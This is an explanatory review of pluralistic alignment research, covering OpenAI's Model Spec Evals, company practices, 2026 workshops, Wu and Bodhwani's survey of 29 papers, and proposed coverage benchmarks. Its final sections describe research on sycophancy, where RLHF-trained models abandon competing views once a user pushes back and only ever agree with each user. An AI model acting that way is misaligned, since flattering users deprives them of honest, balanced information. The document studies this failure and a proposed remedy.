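In March 2026 OpenAI released a test of how well its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 separate clauses. Each conversation comes with a note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the conversation and the note, and scores the model's response from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the response passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

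| Model | Share of responses that pass |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement over GPT-4o is large, although Guo and Wolfe note that some of it comes from testing older models against newer rules. GPT-5 Thinking leads GPT-5.4 Thinking by about 12 conversations and is also the grader. Researchers checked the notes on compliance against responses that people had labelled, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that GPT-5 rates its own responses too highly.

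The test measures whether OpenAI's models obey its rules, including those on objectivity and perspectives, but it is weak evidence of pluralism. It has 596 conversations for 225 clauses, or between two and three per clause on average, so only a handful of cases test how a model handles contested questions. Guo and Wolfe themselves call it a low-resolution view. The grading also involves no members of the public. A model decides whether an answer complies with a clause, whereas OvertonBench asks people whether an answer represents them. A response could pass and still leave out a view that a third of people hold.

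The same reservation applies to tests of political even-handedness, which compare how a model treats opposing sides. A tester might ask for one essay in favour of a full smartphone ban and another against any ban, then check that the model is equally willing to write both and argues them equally thoroughly and well. This catches a chatbot that writes eloquently for one party and grudgingly for the other. But neither essay represents people who want a ban only during lessons, so an even-handed model may still not cover their view. A model that refused both requests would also count as even-handed, unless the tester counted refusals separately.

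The public-constitution experiment came closer to measuring population match. As a check, Anthropic ran OpinionQA on its two experimental models and on Claude Instant 1.2, which customers were already using. Claude Instant was slightly more balanced between liberals and conservatives than either experimental model. The comparison was part of a 2023 research project, not a test that a new model has to pass before release.

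### How far each company went

The table shows each company's grade on the four degrees. A dash means none of the work described above is relevant to the question. The company may still have such a rule or test.

| Company | Staff publish research | A published rule asks for it | Tests of released models measure it | Training is shown to target it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes: the 2025 survey and its data | Partly: objectivity by default, other perspectives on request | Partly: compliance with the rules, but not coverage, faithful steering or population match | Stated as an aim, not demonstrated |
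| Anthropic | Yes: GlobalOpinionQA and the public constitution | In the experimental constitution of 2023 | Once, in research: OpinionQA on Claude Instant 1.2 | In an experimental model only |
| Google DeepMind | Yes: consensus statements and Value Profiles | – | – | In research systems only |
| Meta | Yes: Community Alignment | – | – | In research models only |

All four developers have published research, but the evidence decreases from left to right across the table. In the work listed in the last column, Bakker and colleagues trained a model to find agreement, Anthropic trained one on a principle about presenting all sides, and Meta's researchers trained models on deliberately varied answers. The public did not use any of these models.

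OpenAI is the only one of the four with an entry in every column that concerns a product, but its last entry is weak. The company says it trains its models towards the Spec and tests them against it. It also calls the Spec a description of the behaviour it wants, which leaves out most of how the company produces that behaviour. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said when it published the October version that its current models didn't fully reflect it, and that it was exploring new training methods.

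Influence has also run from the companies to academic research. The consensus-statement system and the public constitution came out before the roadmap, so they were not applications of it, and the roadmap took its family of welfare functions from DeepMind. The history is therefore only partly one of companies being slow to adopt an academic programme.

### Reasons for other choices

OpenAI defends its defaults partly on grounds of autonomy. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, it argues that if it trained models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a vast number of people. It prefers to set a few firm limits and allow wide freedom within them. This supports steerable pluralism fairly directly, but it supports Overton pluralism less, because users who can choose a perspective may never see another.

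But choosing defaults is a moral decision too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) concedes that its defaults won't work for all users and contexts, and the company described a model's defaults as powerful in its survey report. Many people will never change them, so they will get the behavior OpenAI chose even though they are free to steer the model.

Another reason is predictability. OpenAI wants rules specific enough to reduce variation across similar prompts, so that people can anticipate what a model will do and tell a fault from an intended behaviour. Distributional pluralism would increase that variation. Two parents at the same school could ask the same question about smartphones and receive contrary advice. A company would struggle to explain this to either parent, let alone test for it. The roadmap never proposed distributional pluralism for every use, so its absence from OpenAI's rules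 doesn't mean the company failed to learn from the research.

Some of the limits on steering exist for safety. A model that will argue any position for anyone can also write propaganda tailored to each of millions of readers. A participant who ranks a persuasive political message highly is judging only that message, while the company has to consider what happens when a campaign requests a million of them. This is a fair reason for staff to overrule a popular preference, but it also gives them wide discretion, because outsiders can't easily check a risk that appears only at scale.

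According to thezvi, OpenAI's Spec consists of rules for action, while Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue, and the October revision widened the gap. A model with a settled character can still describe views it doesn't share, so Anthropic's approach is compatible with Overton pluralism. It is harder to reconcile with answering as a random member of the population would, because the model's convictions would then change from one conversation to the next, leaving it with hardly any character.

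OpenAI's report on the 2025 survey suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults, each reflecting a different perspective or system of values. This would go further than anything in the table and would use the disagreements that the survey set aside. Someone would still have to decide which set a new user gets. Assigning it by country would bring back the coarse labels that predict individuals poorly, and inferring it from a person's conversations would conflict with OpenAI's own rule against guessing what people want to hear. Asking each user to choose would avoid both problems, but only for those who answer.

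## Workshops, surveys and a second roadmap

Large conferences on machine learning and language processing also host workshops, short meetings on a single topic where researchers present early work. Several have dealt with disagreement between people, first as a problem in labelling data and later in deciding how chatbots should behave.

| Workshop | Conference | Date | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLPerspectives, first edition | LREC | 2022 | Proceedings with at least 14 papers |
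| Pluralistic Alignment Workshop | NeurIPS | 2024 | Include *Representative Social Choice* |
| Pluralistic Alignment Workshop | ICML, Seoul | 11 July 2026 | Not a formal publication |
| PANDORA | EMNLP, Budapest | October 2026 | Published proceedings |
| PlurVA-LLM | AACL, Zhuhai | Scheduled for 10 November 2026 | Proceedings planned |

NLPerspectives grew out of the debate about annotators. Wu and Bodhwani cite two papers from its first edition, but they treat perspectivism as a neighbouring field. Perspectivists preserve people's conflicting judgments, while pluralistic alignment researchers have to decide what a model should do with them.

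The NeurIPS workshop took its name from the term the roadmap had put forward that year. Tianyi Qiu, an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, had a paper accepted there. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) considers decisions that involve too many people and issues to ask everyone about everything. Such decisions have to rest on a sample of pairs, each of one person and one issue. OvertonBench later collected data of this kind. Its 1,208 participants and 60 questions make 72,480 possible pairs, and the researchers saw 5% of them because each participant answered three questions.

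Qiu treats this as a problem in statistical learning. A voting rule that suits the sampled pairs may not suit the rest, just as a model can fit its training data and fail on new data. Qiu proves results about when a rule chosen on the sample also suits the other pairs. Qiu also proves impossibility theorems similar to Kenneth Arrow's, which showed that no way of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. A larger sample reduces the risk that the rule fails on other pairs, but it does not get around the impossibility theorems.

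### The 2026 workshops

The organisers of the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop at ICML 2026 invited papers from philosophy, machine learning, human-computer interaction, social science and policy studies (*Pluralistic Alignment @ ICML 2026 Workshop*, 2026). Suggested topics included privacy, democratic procedures, and what to do when a pluralistic system represents values that some cultural groups find offensive. Four of the nine organisers were at the University of Washington, where most of the 2024 roadmap's authors had worked. Among the organisers, Taylor Sorensen and Liwei Jiang had worked on both the roadmap and Value Kaleidoscope, and Maarten Sap had worked on Value Kaleidoscope.

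The organisers reported a high volume of submissions, without giving a figure, and required every paper to have an author who would review for the workshop. They accepted work in progress and scheduled decisions two weeks after the submission deadline, so acceptance at the workshop is weaker evidence of quality than acceptance at the main conference. By October, Wu and Bodhwani had cited two of the workshop's papers.

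PANDORA brought together research on annotators and research on chatbots. The editors of its proceedings include Barbara Plank, who had proposed the term "human label variation", and Nouha Dziri, a co-author of the 2024 roadmap. The organizers asked for work on how to separate error from meaningful variation, which Basile and colleagues had listed as an open problem five years earlier. They also asked when pluralism is beneficial and when a system needs consensus instead (PANDORA Workshop, 2026).

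One paper accepted at PANDORA, *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, tests whether models that simulate survey respondents preserve the differences between countries. Suppose 40% of people in one country and 60% in another support a policy. A model that answers 50% for both is off by 10 points in each country and erases the difference between them. A model that answers 30% and 70% is off by the same amount but doubles the difference. Both models would get the same score if only the error in each country were measured.

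None of the eight organisers of PlurVA-LLM wrote the 2024 roadmap, and five work at universities in mainland China or Macau. In their call for papers, posted by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2026), they complain that most research aligns models to a single core value. They also announced a shared task, a competition in which teams build systems for the same problem. It would test models' values and moral reasoning in adversarial, everyday and principle-driven settings.

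Vihindi Kotalawala and Nevidu Jayatilleke entered a system that covers China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. Given a country's name, it must make value judgments consistent with that country. Wu and Bodhwani classify this as steerable pluralism because the evaluation does not compare the system's answers with how opinion divides within each country. A system could do well by learning the prevailing norm while leaving out everyone who rejects it.

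### Seventy papers, twenty-nine in the matrix

Other publications also indicated that pluralistic alignment had become a recognised topic. Ziems and colleagues gave it a section in their general review of human-centred language models, and a University of Washington dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, was devoted entirely to it. The most detailed review of the research is Wu and Bodhwani's survey of October 2026. They ask of every paper which form of pluralism the researchers tested and whose judgments decided whether the model succeeded.

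1. They searched for phrases such as "pluralistic alignment", "heterogeneous preferences" and "survey response distributions", and followed citations backwards and forwards.
2. From titles and abstracts, they kept papers on differing human preferences, pluralistic behaviour or reusable data about disagreement.
3. They then separated papers that deal with pluralistic alignment, directly or from an adjacent field, from those that merely support the argument. This left 70 works.
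4. They placed a paper in a matrix only if its design or evaluation specified both a form of pluralism and a human reference population. Twenty-nine papers qualified.

A paper that tests two things can appear in two cells, so the 29 papers produce 38 assignments.

| Form | Whole population | Countries and regions | Subgroups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
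| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 7 | 17 | 14 | 38 |

Santurkar and colleagues' study of American polls, for example, falls into three cells: distributional pluralism for the whole public, distributional pluralism for subgroups, and steerable pluralism for subgroups.

A paper belongs in the subgroup column only if it compares the model with what members of that subgroup actually said. Putting "a woman aged 30" in a prompt or balancing a sample by age and sex is not enough. PRISM is outside the matrix because it records individuals' preferences without setting a population as the target, and PERSONA is outside because its people are invented.

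Exclusion is therefore no verdict on a paper's importance. The 41 works outside the matrix include the 2024 roadmap, Value Kaleidoscope and Community Alignment.

### What the counts can support

Wu and Bodhwani say that their totals describe the papers their method found, not the whole field. A search for "Overton pluralism" will miss papers that measure the same thing under another name. And because they expanded the collection by following citations, there is no initial list of search results to use in calculating what share they kept.

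They also say that no second person independently classified the papers in the survey. Some of the decisions could have gone the other way. The written rule for the Overton row requires evidence of both coverage and validity, but OvertonBench measures only coverage. The paper that introduced OP-GRPO rewards coverage and penalises repetition, but does not check whether people support the extra views. A strict reading of the rule would leave only two papers in the row. The study of Reddit threads reports both measures. The other paper is the study of open-ended writing by Yang and colleagues, which Wu and Bodhwani themselves mark as borderline because Yang and colleagues describe their work as distributional.

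A lenient reader would instead add Modular Pluralism and VITAL to the Overton row, bringing it to six. Both papers measured coverage of the values in ValuePrism, and crowdworkers had approved most of a sample of those values. Both are already in the matrix, but only for steering and for matching national polls.

The distributional row has a similar problem. According to the coding notes, four of its ten country assignments rest on GlobalOpinionQA. Spectrum Tuning tested its models on the same dataset but is not in the matrix, and the general rules don't make clear why.

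None of these changes would reverse the main pattern, since even six is far below 16 or 18. A plausible explanation for the imbalance is that pollsters have already asked people in many countries what they think, so anyone with a new method can compare its answers with published percentages. No list of the reasonable answers to a question existed, so building OvertonBench meant recruiting more than a thousand people to make one. Several papers reuse GlobalOpinionQA and would share any flaw in it, so the ten assignments are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

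The survey shows how recent the work is. Of the 29 papers in the matrix, two are dated 2023, three 2024, nine 2025 and fifteen 2026, with the last year incomplete. The three papers that Wu and Bodhwani added in their final update of 14 October all came from the new workshops, two from PANDORA and one from PlurVA-LLM. Wu is the first author of one of the PANDORA papers.

### The missing test

No paper in the survey tests Overton coverage separately for countries or subgroups, which Wu and Bodhwani regard as the clearest gap in the matrix. The other empty cell, steering towards a whole population, is a less important gap because researchers who steer a model towards a general outlook often have no particular population in mind.

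A pooled score can hide whose views an answer leaves out. Suppose people hold four views on whether schools should ban smartphones: a ban all day, a ban during lessons, no ban, and a choice for each school. People over 60 support only the all-day ban and the ban during lessons. People under 30 support every option except the all-day ban. If a chatbot's answer sets out only the all-day ban and the ban during lessons, it covers both views supported by people over 60 but only one of the three supported by people under 30.

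| Reference population | Views its members support | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Over 60 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Under 30 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The answer covers everything the older group thinks and a third of what the younger group thinks. A reader who saw only the overall score of 0.50 could assume the answer was equally incomplete for everybody.

Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark that would detect this. Researchers would put the same contested question to several well-sampled groups, collect possible answers, and record which answers each group considers relevant or defensible. A model would then get a coverage score and a validity score for each group. A stereotype would not raise either score, because a view counts as a group's own only if members of the group support it. The data would also show which views are supported across all the groups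 and which mainly in one, and a chatbot could pass this information on to users.

Sample size is the main practical obstacle. OvertonBench had about 60 people per question, and dividing them into five equal groups would leave 12 in each, too few to find a minority within any one group. Keeping 60 people per question in each of five countries would take about 6,000 participants. That would be expensive but possible, since Meta's researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for the study behind Community Alignment.

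More participants wouldn't settle what counts as reasonable, though. Members of one group may disagree about whether a view is defensible, and groups may disagree about each other's views. Wu and Bodhwani would record these disagreements, which is sensible, but anyone who computes a score still has to set a threshold of support, as the 2024 roadmap's definition required.

### What a result should report

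Wu and Bodhwani suggest a minimum standard for the results that researchers already publish. A paper should state which form of pluralism it claims, who the reference population is and how the researchers sampled it. It should also explain how they collected people's judgments, which answers people could choose from, how they obtained the model's answers, and which measure tests the claim. It should report the size of any subgroup it draws a conclusion about, and the uncertainty of that conclusion.

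Such a standard would have made several results in this literature easier to interpret. For example, a reader who sees "coverage of 47%" needs to know whether GPT-4 or a thousand Americans supplied the list of viewpoints.

A single measure can also miss a model's omission of less common answers, the failure that matters most to a pluralist. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a subgroup that splits 70, 20 and 10% over three answers, and a model that predicts 70, 30 and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, which looks like a good match, but the model gives no probability to an answer that 10% of the subgroup would choose. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting separately whether a model keeps the less common answers.

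A model's measured error also depends on how researchers average over groups. Suppose a population of 1,000 has groups of 800, 150 and 50 people, and a model's errors for them are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. The error is 0.075 averaged over people, 0.18 averaged over groups, and 0.40 for the worst-served group. All three figures are correct, and Wu and Bodhwani say that the choice between them should depend on what the researcher claims. Someone who claims to reproduce national opinion can report the average over people, but someone who claims that a model serves minorities has to report the error for the worst-served group.

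They also want researchers to separate describing what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. A model that estimates public opinion should give a view held by 10% of people a weight of 10%, while a tool for public debate might deliberately give that view as much space as the others. Both designs are defensible, but a good score on one is not evidence of success on the other, and if a paper does not state which it intends, no result can count as a failure.

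### From answers to users

Sorensen and colleagues ended the 2024 roadmap by recommending finer tests of how pluralistic models are, continued debate about what to align models to and how far users should be able to customise them, and new training techniques. Wu and Bodhwani classify 15 of the 29 papers in the matrix as mainly contributing a method or system, and the other 14 as contributing datasets, benchmarks, analyses or ways of evaluating models. Researchers evidently took up the recommendations for tests and techniques. The matrix leaves out purely philosophical papers because they have no human reference population, so it cannot show how the debate about values went.

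In July 2026 Elinor Poole-Dayan, Jillian Fisher, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Jacob Andreas, Mitchell Gordon and Michiel Bakker released a second roadmap, *A Roadmap to Impactful Pluralistic Alignment Research*. Fisher and Gordon had also worked on the first, but its lead author, Sorensen, did not work on the second. Poole-Dayan and Bakker had built OvertonBench, and Bakker had led DeepMind's work on consensus statements. Gordon had helped run OpenAI's 2025 survey, so the group had experience with both academic benchmarks and a developer's rules. Gordon and Kasirzadeh were also listed as speakers at that month's workshop in Seoul.

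Wu and Bodhwani cite the second roadmap in arguing for interaction studies, in which researchers watch people use a system instead of scoring its replies to a fixed list of questions. They say such studies could test whether users can discover views other than the first one they see, steer a system predictably, and correct its mistaken assumptions about them. None of the 2024 definitions covers these abilities directly. For example, a benchmark might show that a steerable chatbot argues perfectly for a lessons-only ban when asked, but a parent who has never heard of such a ban would not know to ask.

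*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, released two months before the second roadmap, makes a stronger case for studying conversations. It argues that pluralistic alignment is incomplete if researchers treat it only as combining many people's preferences. RLHF rewards answers that people like, and people often like to hear that they are right, so a model may drop a competing view as soon as a user pushes back. If developers then train on the user's approval, the next model also learns to give way.

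Population scores might not reveal the problem. Suppose 60% of users favour an all-day smartphone ban, 40% oppose one, and all of them tell the chatbot their view. A chatbot that agrees with everyone will support the ban in 60% of conversations and oppose it in 40%. Its answers match the population's views exactly, with a Jensen-Shannon distance of zero, but it never shows users an opposing view.

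The paper proposes a remedy called "repair", which consists of three conversational habits. A model should say when its view is only partial, point out conflicts of values instead of smoothing them over, and change its position in response to good reasons, not pressure. The paper combines these habits in a Pluralistic Repair Score.

Its experiment tested two frontier models with prompts designed to apply pressure, and found the gap that the score is meant to measure. Testing two models can illustrate the fault but can't show how common it is, and the prompts were scripted rather than taken from real users. The study of Reddit threads also found sycophancy, which provides some independent support. The claim that the fault passes from one generation of models to the next is harder to check, because doing so would require tracing a developer's feedback data from users' conversations into the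 training of a later model.
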